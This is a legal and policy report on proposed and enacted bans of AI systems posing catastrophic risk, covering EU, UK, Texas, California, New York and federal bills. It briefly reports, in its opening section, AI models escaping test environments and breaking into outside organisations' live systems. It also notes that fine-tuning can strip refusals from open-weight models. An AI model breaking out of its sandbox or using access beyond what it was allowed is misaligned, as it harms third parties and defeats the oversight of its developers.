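# Bans on AI systems that pose catastrophic risk: legal design and enforceability

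## What it means to ban an AI system, and where the law stands

A ban on an AI system is a law that prohibits building, keeping, supplying or running it, whatever precautions the developer takes. This report covers bans that respond to catastrophic risk, the risk of harm above a threshold set by statute, usually a number of deaths or an amount of damage. They target frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, and artificial superintelligence, roughly AI that exceeds human ability in most or all cognitive tasks.

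Legislators in London and Washington introduced bills to ban superintelligence in September 2026, after a summer of testing accidents described in Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped the closed environments where it was testing their hacking skills and had broken into the live systems of Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. Anthropic then checked its own tests and found that its models had compromised three organisations, apparently because the company and its testing partner had misunderstood each other about internet access.

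Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont, the best-known sponsor of a ban, has acknowledged that the experts' fears may be misplaced, but he told the Senate he would "rather be safe than sorry" (Giella, 2026, *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*). Critics reply that slowing American development could make the country less competitive, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper.

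### How a model comes to exist and spread

A model begins as a very large set of numbers, called parameters, with more or less random values. In training, software feeds the model text and other data, measures how badly it predicts the next piece, and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. The software repeats these steps an enormous number of times. Training a frontier model occupies thousands of specialised chips in a data centre for weeks or months.

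Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in that process, which engineers count in FLOP (floating-point operations) and write as a power of ten. A common rule of thumb is

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters in use at each step and D is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training data. Amazon's new model Ergo makes a convenient example. Jeff Bezos unveiled it on 1 December 2026 with 1.1 trillion parameters, of which 55 billion are active for any one token, as Phillips (2026), in *Call Me A Radical*, reports. Each token of training data would cost a model of that shape about 330 billion operations. It would pass 10^25 operations, the line in one of the American bills, after roughly 30 trillion tokens.

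The finished numbers, called the model weights, are stored in a file, and anyone with that file and suitable hardware can run the model. At one byte per number, Ergo's weights would take up about 1.1 terabytes, which fits on a portable hard drive. Running the model requires a server with several expensive chips, but copying it requires only storage and a network connection. Developers also change the weights after the main training run by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on a smaller set of data to add or remove a skill or style. Fine-tuning usually needs a tiny fraction of the original compute.

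Deployment means making the model available for use, and a company can do that for its own staff well before any public launch. Phillips reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has promised a two-week wait before the company's researchers use any new frontier model to help develop its successors. Anthropic will also delay the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks. No law requires either delay.

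A developer that releases a model to outsiders can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access, so it can cut off a customer or switch the model off. Or it can publish the weights as an open-weight model, which anyone may download. Bezos offered Ergo both ways, on the user's own hardware or on Amazon's cloud service. If a court ordered Amazon to withdraw Ergo, the company could stop serving it the same day, but the downloaded copies would still work.

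A legislature can apply a ban at any point on this path, and its choice determines whom the authorities have to watch. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill of 25 March, targets the buildings, so the authorities would have to watch builders and data-centre operators, who cannot easily hide. A ban on training would require them to watch the few companies that can assemble enough chips, along with the cloud companies that rent chips out. A ban that covers fine-tuning or possession would require them to watch anyone who holds a copy of the weights.

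A ban on release alone would require regulators to monitor the fewest people, but it would not cover harm that a system causes before release. For example, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, and a law that forbade only supplying models to customers would not have applied.

Most drafters have therefore covered several stages. The British bill, as quoted by Mondaq, would forbid the "development, deployment and operation" of superintelligence. According to The Standard, the American bill would impose a pause during which nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system or deploy an unreleased one. Read literally, that would let companies keep selling today's products but not improve them. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the same bill, also covers earlier and later stages. It counts a system as superintelligent if someone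 could "easily" modify it to reach the forbidden level, and it would have a federal agency supervise the destruction of any superintelligence that exists.

A separate British proposal would apply only to systems already running. TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems* describes an amendment from Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, that would create a last-resort power to halt a runaway system before it could compromise critical national infrastructure. The government has since rejected a kill switch, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

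### Bans, pauses, licences and duties to disclose

A ban in the strict sense has no conditions under which the banned system becomes legal. Under the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders wrote with Representative Greg Casar of Texas, a developer who proved that its superintelligence was safe would still be breaking the law.

A conditional ban forbids an act until a developer or an official meets a stated condition. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed something like this at the end of November. Phillips quotes them as writing that progress past successive capability thresholds "should require demonstrating that sufficient safeguards are in place".

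A pause, or moratorium, ends on a set date or when some event occurs. The Sanders and Casar bill also includes a pause, which would halt advanced AI development until a new federal regulator has safety rules, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*.

A licence is permission that an authority grants to a particular applicant, and it is the most familiar way to lift a conditional ban. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would impose a pause, after which developers of advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*.

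A transparency duty lets a developer go ahead as long as it discloses certain things. California's SB 53, for instance, requires the largest frontier developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risk.

Some proposals fit none of these neatly. According to Congress Docket, an unofficial site that summarises bills, Senate bill S. 2938 would have the Department of Energy run standardised and classified tests of advanced systems, including attempts to break their safeguards, and would fine violators at least $1,000,000 a day.

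In practice, bans, licensing and transparency duties differ mostly in who has to prove what. Under a ban, a prosecutor has to show that the accused built a system that fits the definition, so nearly all the argument is about the definition. Under licensing, the applicant has to show that the model is safe enough, so the argument is about the quality of the evidence. Under a transparency duty, an authority may learn that a model is dangerous and still have no power to stop it.

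A pause or a conditional ban can work as an indefinite ban. As The Standard describes it, the American pause would last until the new department was fully staffed and had made its rules. If a later Congress declined to fund the staff, the pause would never end, and it would work as a ban on every system above the compute threshold. A conditional ban has the same effect if nobody knows how to meet the condition.

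### The position in December 2026

At the start of December 2026, neither the United Kingdom nor the United States had a national law that banned a general-purpose model because of catastrophic risk. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights found that British regulators cannot test a model before release or block its release, and that developers work with the government's AI Security Institute only voluntarily, according to ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*. The committee's chair, the Labour MP Alex Sobel, also sponsors the British bill, so he has an interest in the result, but the committee is cross-party and anyone can check its finding about which powers exist.

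The evidence for other countries is thinner. TechRadar, citing the BBC, wrote that Sobel's bill would make the UK the first G7 country to halt the development of superintelligence, which implies that no other member had done so by September. That claim covers only superintelligence and only the G7, so it is not evidence about China.

The European Union's AI Act bans particular practices, such as harmful subliminal manipulation. For general-purpose models with "systemic risk", its term for the most serious dangers, the Act instead requires providers to assess and reduce the risk.

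New York is the hardest case to classify. The version of its RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited developers from deploying a frontier model that would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", which is a conditional ban based on catastrophic risk. Most commentary described that version, but the governor agreed amendments with lawmakers before signing, so whether New York has such a ban depends on the final wording.

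| Jurisdiction | Instrument | What it forbids | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Executive Order 14409 | No model; it sets up voluntary government access before release | In force since June 2026 |
| United States | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493, H.R. 10538) | Superintelligence, permanently; advanced AI development, until a new department has rules | Bill, in committee since September 2026 |
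| United States | Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act (S. 4214) | AI data-centre development, for a time | Bill, before the Senate since March 2026 |
| California | SB 53 | No model; it requires disclosure | In force |
| United Kingdom | Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill | Developing, deploying or operating superintelligence | Private member's bill; second reading set for 13 November 2026; no government support |
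| European Union | AI Act | Listed practices, not general-purpose models as such | In force, in stages |

The British bill has some support in Parliament but is unlikely to become law. More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back it, but the government replied that a ban was not the right approach, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). Private members' bills seldom become law without the government's help, and Mondaq expected this one to make little further progress.

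In Washington, the president is the obstacle. On 2 June 2026 Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order focuses on computer security. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* summarises it as treating AI as both a strategic asset and an emerging means of attack. A model that could help design a pathogen but was not especially good at hacking would apparently not be covered.

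The administration also rejects licensing in the order, which states that nothing "in this section" should be read as authorising a compulsory scheme under which developers would need the government's permission to build or release a new model. This wording is narrower than press accounts, including The Standard's, which describe the order as ruling out mandatory licences for new models. The clause stops officials from making the voluntary scheme compulsory, but it does not bind Congress, which can create a licence or a ban by statute, or restrict state legislatures. Nor could a developer rely on it in court against a federal agency, because the order ends with the usual statement that it creates no enforceable rights. The clause does indicate fairly clearly what Trump would sign or veto, since in the order's opening section the administration refuses to "stifle this innovation with overly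 burdensome regulation".

Control of Congress is about to pass to the Democrats, who won both chambers in the elections of 3 November 2026, as NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026) and the Associated Press' *Democrats usher in a new era with their resounding sweep* (2026) report. By Giella's count, voters also approved 46 of 47 measures restricting data-centre development, though these measures do not restrict AI models themselves.

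On 2 December Sanders declared AI a national emergency on the Senate floor. This changed no law, since only the president can formally declare an emergency under the National Emergencies Act. Gioino (2026), in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*, reports in Fortune that no vote followed and that the bill had not moved since it reached the Senate Commerce Committee in September. An unpassed bill expires when that Congress ends, so Sanders has to reintroduce it, which Gioino reports he plans to do when the new Congress meets in January. Curi (2026), in *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency*, also reported for Axios that he planned to reintroduce it next year.

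A Democratic majority makes a hearing and perhaps a vote more likely, but enactment is still a long way off. National Law Review's *2026 Midterm Election* (2026) reported at least 54 Democratic senators, with two races still open, and more than 250 Democratic members of the House. Ending a filibuster in the Senate takes 60 votes. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, which is 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. Even if every Democrat voted to override, they would need about a dozen Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives, and there is no sign yet that Democrats are united on this bill. Sanders is due to chair the Senate's health, education and labour committee, where he can hold hearings on AI, but his bill went to the Commerce Committee and a new version may well go there again.

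## Enacted bans on particular uses and purpose-built tools

Legislatures in Europe and the United States have already outlawed some AI products and practices, though Congress has not yet voted on banning superintelligence. Some of these laws ban a use, meaning something a person does with an AI system, such as scanning the faces in a crowd. Others ban a purpose by forbidding anyone to make or supply a tool for a stated end, so a case depends on what the maker intended or what the tool is for. A ban on a capability would go further and forbid a system because of what it can do, regardless of what its maker and users intend.

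The choice matters most for general-purpose models. Suppose a company trains a model on a broad range of text and then discovers that it can help someone with modest training redesign a virus to spread more easily. The company didn't intend this. The model learned the biology along with everything else, and almost all of its customers use it for emails and computer code. The bans described below would mostly not apply to that company, usually because of a few words in each statute.

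### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act contains the longest list of AI bans. Eight prohibitions have applied since February 2025, and two more since 2 December 2026. Most of them cover three acts. A provider, usually the developer, may not place a prohibited system on the market, which means making it available in the EU for the first time in the course of business, even free of charge. No one may put it into service, either by supplying it to a customer for first use or by starting to use it in-house for its intended purpose. A deployer, the person or organisation that runs the system, may not use it. The table follows the text in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act.

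| Practice | Acts covered | Main limit or exception |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulating or deceiving people | Supply and use | Significant harm must follow or be reasonably likely |
| Exploiting age, disability or poverty | Supply and use | Same harm test |
| Intimate imagery without consent (new) | Supply and use | Adequate safeguards protect providers of general tools |
| Child sexual abuse material (new) | Supply and use | Same, plus lawful police work and testing |
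| Social scoring | Supply and use | Resulting treatment must be unjustified, disproportionate or unrelated to the original context |
| Predicting crime from a person's profile alone | Supply and use | Support for human assessments based on objective facts |
| Building face databases by untargeted scraping | Supply and use | None stated |
| Inferring emotions at work or in education | Supply and use | Medical or safety reasons |
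| Sorting people by race, politics and similar traits from biometric data | Supply and use | Labelling of lawfully acquired datasets |
| Live facial recognition and similar identification by police in public | Use only | Listed purposes, with prior authorisation |

The ban on police use of live identification is conditional. Officers may use it to search for missing people or abduction victims, to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, or to find a suspect in a serious crime. They need approval from a judge or an independent authority. In an emergency they can start without it and apply within 24 hours, but if approval is refused, they must stop at once and delete what they gathered.

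None of the listed bans covers training a system or keeping a copy of one. The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a system reaches the market, except testing in real-world conditions, and it exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A company could therefore build any of the banned systems in its laboratory without breaking Article 5. It could apparently also sell them abroad. *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), from the digital-rights network EDRi, complains that companies continue to export AI systems that are illegal in the EU. The Act's general exemption for free and open-source software does not extend to Article 5.

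The manipulation ban is a good example of how much an authority may have to prove. It applies only if all of the following are true:

- The system uses subliminal techniques, or techniques that are purposefully manipulative or deceptive.
- The objective or the effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- They take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
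- The result is significant harm to them or to someone else, or a reasonable likelihood of it.

The statute covers systems with the objective *or* the effect of distorting behaviour, so an authority need not show that the provider meant to distort it. However, the word "purposefully" still requires some intent, at least for manipulative and deceptive techniques. According to a recital (part of the explanatory preamble) reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the harm may accumulate over time, and an intention to distort behaviour should not be assumed when the distortion comes from factors outside the AI system.

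The ban on scraping faces is much simpler and requires no proof of harm. An authority has to show that an AI system created or expanded a facial recognition database through untargeted scraping of facial images from the internet or CCTV footage. The company's own records of what its software collected would probably settle most cases, though lawyers could still argue over how narrow a search must be to count as targeted.

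Neither provision would restrict a company whose model can redesign a virus, because a person who asks the model for that kind of help has already decided what to do, and the model has not impaired anyone's decision. More broadly, Article 5 is a closed list, and no entry on it concerns weapons, hacking or loss of human control.

The list also applies to AI systems, whereas the Act defines general-purpose AI models separately, as models that companies can build into many different systems. A chatbot built on such a model is a system, so Article 5 would apply to the chatbot if it fitted an entry on the list. The Act addresses the dangers of the model itself through its systemic-risk duties and a separate power for the European Commission to restrict or withdraw a model.

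Even for the listed practices, the boundaries are not clear-cut. The German regulator, Bundesnetzagentur, tells companies in *Prohibited practices* that Article 5 needs a case-by-case assessment. The main aid to interpretation, the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), is not binding.

### The bans that began on 2 December 2026

The two new entries are closer to the pathogen problem, although their subject is different. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation that amends the AI Act, prohibits AI systems that generate or alter realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person engaged in sexually explicit activity, without explicit consent. A companion provision covers child sexual abuse material. Legislators had in mind "nudification" apps,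 which undress people in photographs.

Almost any good image generator can produce such pictures, so a ban on every system with the capability would have outlawed the whole product category. The drafters instead made a provider liable for supplying a system that it intends for making the material. A provider is also liable for a system that it intends for something else if the system meets two conditions. Its design, training or capabilities must make the material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification, and it must lack reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent that outcome and to correct observed or reported misuse.

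The ban extends well beyond nudification apps to providers of general-purpose products, according to *Next stop on the digital omnibus*, a client briefing by the law firm Paul, Weiss. The recitals list measures these providers might take, including cleaning the training data, training the system to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abuse. Safeguards count as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood.

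The bans mainly target providers, and only when they supply a system. Under the recitals, providers may keep developing the technical capability to generate images. A deployer breaks the law only by using a system to make the forbidden material on purpose. A designer who uses a badly protected image generator for ordinary advertising therefore doesn't break the law, even if the provider does, and neither does someone who produces a forbidden image by accident. A private individual who makes such images at home is largely outside the AI Act, because its definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional activity. That conduct is left to ordinary criminal law, as the recitals expressly allow.

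The rule's application to models is the least certain. Regulators can look at how a provider trained a system and what it can do, but the offence is supplying the system. A developer that publishes only model weights can therefore argue that it has supplied a model, and that whoever adds an interface supplies the system. But the recitals mention open-source releases when discussing what corrective measures a regulator can reasonably expect, so legislators evidently did not think open release put a product outside the rule.

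A legislature could adapt this clause to pathogens by forbidding anyone to supply a system if help with designing a dangerous virus was a foreseeable and reproducible outcome and the provider lacked adequate safeguards. The company in the example would then break the law unless it had good filters, even though it never wanted the capability. This would be a conditional ban that starts from a capability. The existing clause is probably the most useful enacted model for anyone drafting a ban on AI systems that pose catastrophic risk.

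A ban written for generators of abusive images would be harder to apply to AI tools that design viruses. An investigator can type a request into an image generator and see at once whether the result is illegal, but would need a specialist, and perhaps a laboratory, to know whether a virus design would work. Producing that evidence may itself be dangerous. The standard for safeguards is also a poor fit. Requiring a provider to "sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of abusive images makes sense because every image prevented is a gain. But if one successful attempt could kill thousands of people, a filter that stops 99% of attempts may still be far too weak.

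The phrase "significant technical modification" would also matter more. Fine-tuning can cheaply remove an open-weight model's refusals. If that counts as a significant modification, a provider could legally publish a dangerous model with removable safeguards. If it does not, releasing almost any capable open-weight model would risk breaking the law. The regulation does not settle which reading is right. Neither do the Commission's guidelines, which date from February 2025 and, as Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, points out, do not cover the new prohibitions.

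The amendment moved quickly, which is encouraging for people who want further bans, but a ban aimed at a disaster that has not happened would probably move more slowly. These bans dealt with a harm that people could already see, and almost nobody was defending the products. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, another law firm's note, the Commission's proposal of November 2025 contained neither ban. The Council, which represents the member states, put its version into its negotiating position in March 2026, Parliament added its own at the same time, and the final text was ready by July. In comments to the Council of the European Union (2026), Ireland supported the idea but asked for careful drafting to avoid unintended consequences. EDRi thinks legislators rushed the amendment and should have used the Act's own review procedure for the list of prohibitions.

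### Texas and the developer's intent

Texas chose a standard that is far easier on developers. Governor Greg Abbott signed the Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* in June 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Texas Gov. Abbott Signs AI Measure to Prevent Potential Abuse* (2025) reports that the act's sponsor had earlier dropped a bill, modelled on Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination, that fellow Republicans found too restrictive. Some free-market groups still wanted Abbott to veto the act.

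The act bans developing or deploying an AI system "in a manner that intentionally aims to incite or encourage" a person to harm themselves, harm someone else or commit a crime. Its bans on systems that violate constitutional rights, and on tools for making child sexual abuse images and certain deepfakes, apply only if the prohibited result was the developer's "sole intent". A developer can therefore answer the charge by showing any second purpose, even a flimsy one. The act also expressly provides that unequal results alone are not enough to prove intent to discriminate. The EU's manipulation ban takes nearly the opposite approach, because a harmful effect can replace a harmful objective.

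The version first introduced in the Texas Legislature would also have barred AI systems from intentionally using deceptive trade practices to get around a person's informed decision-making. The final chapter of prohibitions does not include that provision.

The company with the virus-designing model would not be liable under the Texas act, for several reasons. It did not intend harm, and its model answers questions rather than inciting or encouraging anyone. Even if a customer used the model in a way the act prohibits, the act bars courts from holding a defendant liable because another person misused its system. The company would still be protected if its own tests had revealed the danger and it had released the model anyway. Knowing that customers might do harm is not the same as intending them to, and the act gives a defence to a developer that discovers a violation through its own testing.

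The Texas act applies to people who develop a system as well as those who deploy it, whereas Article 5 leaves out development. But only the attorney general can enforce these provisions, and he or she cannot seek a civil penalty over a system that nobody has deployed. This limit mentions only penalties, so the attorney general could perhaps still seek an injunction against unfinished work. A court would have to decide whether the act allows that, and the attorney general would first have to prove what the developer intended.

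Intent standards have the advantage that a company can usually tell whether it is breaking one, and a researcher who discovers a dangerous capability by accident does not become an offender. They suit products like a chatbot that someone has deliberately set up to push users towards suicide. They are nearly useless against accidental capabilities, which include most of the capabilities that worry people about frontier models.

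### Britain's offence for tools made to generate abuse images

The British government took another approach in the Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025. Making or possessing an indecent image of a child, including a realistic computer-generated one, was already a crime. As introduced, the bill would also make it an offence to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a "CSA image-generator", the drafters' term for software that creates such images (CSA stands for child sexual abuse). Anyone relying on the offence should check the final act and its start date, since new British offences often take effect only when ministers make regulations.

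The key phrase, "made or adapted", requires prosecutors to show what the tool is for. They can often do so from the images used for fine-tuning, the file's name, the instructions supplied with it, or the forum where it circulated. They do not need to show that the tool has produced an illegal picture. Because possession is enough, the police can act against a person who has downloaded a tool but never supplied it to anyone, which Article 5 does not allow.

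The word "adapted" matters because offenders rarely train a model from scratch. They fine-tune an open-weight image model on abuse images, and the small file that results would clearly be covered. The original model would not be, even if a skilled user could get illegal pictures out of it, because its developer made it for general use. A ban like this therefore applies to people downstream but not to the original developer. The EU's safeguards clause does the reverse, at least for developers with poor protections.

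Bans on creation and possession also hinder safety testing. To find out whether its model can generate abuse images, a developer has to try to generate them, which may be a crime. In November 2025 the British government proposed an amendment that would let ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection bodies to carry out such tests. The EU addressed the same problem with an exception for conduct that is lawful under national law. According to the recitals, this includes testing a system for compliance.

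If a law on pathogens used the words "made or adapted", it would cover a copy of a general model that someone had fine-tuned on the methods of biological weapons programmes, but again not the company that trained the original. The wording could also cover legitimate work. That is hardly a risk with abuse images, which nobody has a legitimate reason to make, but many researchers adapt AI models to design viruses for vaccines and gene therapy. A tool for designing a virus that enters human cells efficiently could be used to treat people or to kill them. A drafter would need to specify hostile purposes or exempt licensed laboratories, and in either case prosecutors would again have to argue about what someone meant to do.

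### AI and the launch of nuclear weapons

The laws above deal with serious harms to individuals. The closest American law comes to a use ban aimed at catastrophe is Section 1638 of the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2025, which President Biden signed in December 2024. The section declares as US policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". One of the safeguards it names is the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons requires positive human action.

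This is a statement of policy rather than a ban. The section sets no penalty and does not define how much human involvement is enough. A stricter 2023 bill, the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act, would have barred federal spending on using an autonomous weapons system without "meaningful human control" to launch a nuclear weapon, or to select or engage targets for such a launch. Its sponsors included Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu. The bill expired without passing when that Congress ended in January 2025.

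A spending ban is effective here because the government is the only buyer. Congress controls the defence budget, officials know which systems connect to the nuclear arsenal, and the people operating them generally follow orders. Enforcement doesn't depend on finding copies of the software online. The ban is weaker at the earlier stages of a decision, where software could sort the radar data, judge that an attack was under way and recommend a response. A president with a few minutes to decide might accept that recommendation. The 2023 bill would have covered AI that selects targets, but a mistaken warning could still lead humans to launch a nuclear strike themselves.

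Use bans do not help much with the virus example. Developing a biological weapon is already a serious crime in Britain, under the Biological Weapons Act 1974, and in the United States, under a federal statute. A further law against using AI to design one is unlikely to deter someone prepared to commit mass murder. Use bans work best on armies, police forces and companies, which have legal advice and can lose funding. To address a danger that could come from any of a model's millions of users, a legislature has to regulate the model's suppliers.

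### Enforcement so far

No penalty or court judgment under Article 5 or the Texas act appears to have become public by 4 December 2026. The new EU bans had applied for only two days, too short a time to expect either. The older EU prohibitions had applied for longer, but authorities could not fine violations until August 2025, and the Texas act took effect only in January 2026.

This doesn't show whether companies are complying or whether the bans have any effect. A company that quietly drops a product before launch leaves no public trace. In Texas, the attorney general must also give a company written notice and 60 days to fix a violation before suing, and cannot sue if the company fixes it and documents the change. Politics may also play a part. In a signing statement that appears with the Texas Legislature's final text of the bill, Abbott told state agencies to protect Texas's federal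 funding if the federal government later prohibits states from enforcing AI rules.

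## Bills that would ban frontier models by risk or capability

A company whose general-purpose model turns out to be good at redesigning viruses would break almost none of the bans now in force, because it did not intend the model for that purpose. American legislators have proposed four ways to stop such a company by law: banning the release of any model that carries an unreasonable risk, banning release without government testing, banning certain capabilities outright, and halting construction of the data centres where developers train large models.

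### Unreasonable risk in California and New York

California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, in August 2024. It would have barred a developer from releasing a covered model, or using it for anything except training, testing and legal compliance, if there was "an unreasonable risk" that the model would "cause or materially enable a critical harm". Critical harms were disasters such as a mass-casualty attack with a biological weapon. The bill would initially have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train, plus some expensive fine-tuned versions.

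"Unreasonable" comes from negligence law, in which a court weighs the likelihood and severity of a harm against the burden of preventing it. A capability alone would therefore not have made a model illegal. Before release, the virus company would have had to assess whether its model could cause or enable a critical harm, keep records of its tests and take reasonable care to add safeguards. If an unreasonable risk remained, it could not release the model. It could have argued that its filters worked, or that the model added little, since the bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. The company's own test records would probably have been the best evidence against it.

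SB 1047 would also have barred developers from starting to train a covered model until they had protected it against theft, written a safety protocol and built in a way to shut it down completely.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. His point about size is fair. A small model trained only on genetic data could be better at designing viruses than a much larger chatbot, and SB 1047 would not have applied to it. But that is a reason to cover more models, and it doesn't weaken the case for banning the release of dangerous ones.

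Andrew Ng, a Stanford computer scientist, objected more broadly that legislators should regulate the applications of AI, not the general technology. That approach is sensible for lending or medical diagnosis, where the business applying the model could lose its licence or reputation. It is much less useful against someone planning a mass murder, who will ignore any rule about applications.

Anthropic wanted the state to rely mainly on liability after a catastrophe, and lawmakers moved partway towards this approach in their final amendments. But a ban on release is most useful before anyone is hurt.

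The RAISE Act, which New York's legislature passed in June 2025, contained a shorter version of the same ban. It prohibited large developers from deploying a frontier model "if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Deployment included a company's own use of the model, so a developer could not have avoided the ban by keeping a dangerous model for its own staff. But the bill exempted internal use for purposes such as training and evaluation, and the exception for evaluation would probably have covered the tests in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

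New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it. In early 2026, they removed the act's risk-based ban on deploying models and rewrote it to follow California's SB 53. It is now a transparency law that, from 1 January 2027, will require large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours.

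Hochul's stated reason was that building on California's framework would give two leading technology states one benchmark. That framework, SB 53, has no deployment ban because Wiener left it out when he tried again after Newsom's veto, so the veto arguably led to the loss of New York's ban as well as California's. Other pressures may have contributed. Technology companies had lobbied against the original text, and in the month Hochul signed, Trump issued an executive order threatening to sue states over AI laws that his administration considered too burdensome.

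### Compulsory testing in S. 2938

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill from Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would forbid anyone to deploy an advanced AI system in interstate or foreign commerce unless the developer takes part in a Department of Energy testing programme and gives officials the materials they request. Those could include the code, training data and model weights, according to a summary on the bill-tracking site LegisTrack. Unlike SB 1047, the bill would not require a court to decide how much risk is too much. It covers systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. The energy secretary could propose a different definition, but Congress would have to approve it, according to Congress Docket.

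The bill bans the release of a model only if its developer doesn't cooperate with the testing programme, so a model can be released even if it fails the tests. Suppose a company joins the programme and hands over its weights, and the government's testers confirm that its model can make a virus spread more easily. The company has complied and may launch the model the next day. Officials would know about the danger and could warn Congress, but they would need some other law to stop the release.

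If the responsible agency did nothing, a law requiring official approval would keep every model off the market, while a law requiring developers only to comply with the Energy Department's requests would let them sell their models. A drafter who expects an underfunded or hostile administration should probably decide first whether models can be sold when the agency does not act.

Hawley and Blumenthal treat compulsory testing as a first step. Under the U.S. Senate text, the energy secretary would have to send Congress a detailed recommendation for a permanent system within 360 days of enactment. The programme would also develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures". It would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, according to LegisTrack. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee on 29 September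 2025, the day it was introduced, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. It has not become law.

S. 2938 also defines artificial superintelligence, but only to set out what the programme should look for. A system must have every trait on a list, or be easy to modify so that it does. It must be able to work autonomously for long periods and match or exceed human cognitive performance "across most domains or tasks". It must also potentially be able to change itself in ways that circumvent human control, so a highly capable system that could not alter itself would fall outside the definition.

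### What the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act forbids

Sanders and Casar's first summary of their bill uses several of the same phrases as Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, but joins them with "or" instead of requiring all of them. They published that summary on 3 September 2026, before releasing any statutory text. The definition had become narrower by 23 September, when they introduced the bill with a new announcement, which the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* reprints.

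| | Summary of 3 September | Announcement of 23 September |
|---|---|---|
| Level of ability | "match or exceed" humans | "exceeds" humans |
| Breadth | "a broad range of domains or tasks" | "most domains" |
| Systems that someone could easily modify to qualify | Included | Not mentioned |
| Power to do harm | Disempowering humanity, including by "overthrowing or undermining" the US government | Destroying or disempowering humanity, including by "overthrowing the federal government" |

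Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, similarly says the introduced text covers a system that exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or that can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. A lawyer would still want the statutory wording, since announcements tend to shorten it.

The change from "match or exceed" to "exceeds" matters because the first summary would have banned artificial general intelligence as well as superintelligence. Another Senate bill, S. 2604, uses "match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks" to define artificial *general* intelligence, according to the text on Bill Sponsor, a legislative tracking site. Most researchers use that term for AI roughly as capable as a person, and reserve "superintelligence" for something well beyond it. The first summary's ban might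 have applied immediately to models already on sale.

For several years, companies have sold chatbots that match ordinary adults across a fairly broad range of tasks, including translating, writing code, drafting letters and answering exam questions.

Under the later wording, the answer depends on whose performance counts as "human", which neither summary explains. If a court compared the best current models with an average adult, a prosecutor could plausibly argue that the models do better on most kinds of written and technical work. If the court compared them with leading specialists in each field, probably no existing model would qualify. How the court counted domains would matter almost as much. A defence lawyer could divide practical work into dozens of fields in which models are still poor, such as supervising a building site, while a prosecutor could divide mathematics and programming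 into dozens in which they do well.

In *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the technology blogger Ganglani (2026) claims that nothing on the market comes close to meeting the definition, because the best language models still fail at tasks that a competent intern can handle. This is weak evidence, because a model could fail at many such tasks and still exceed humans in most domains, which is all the definition requires.

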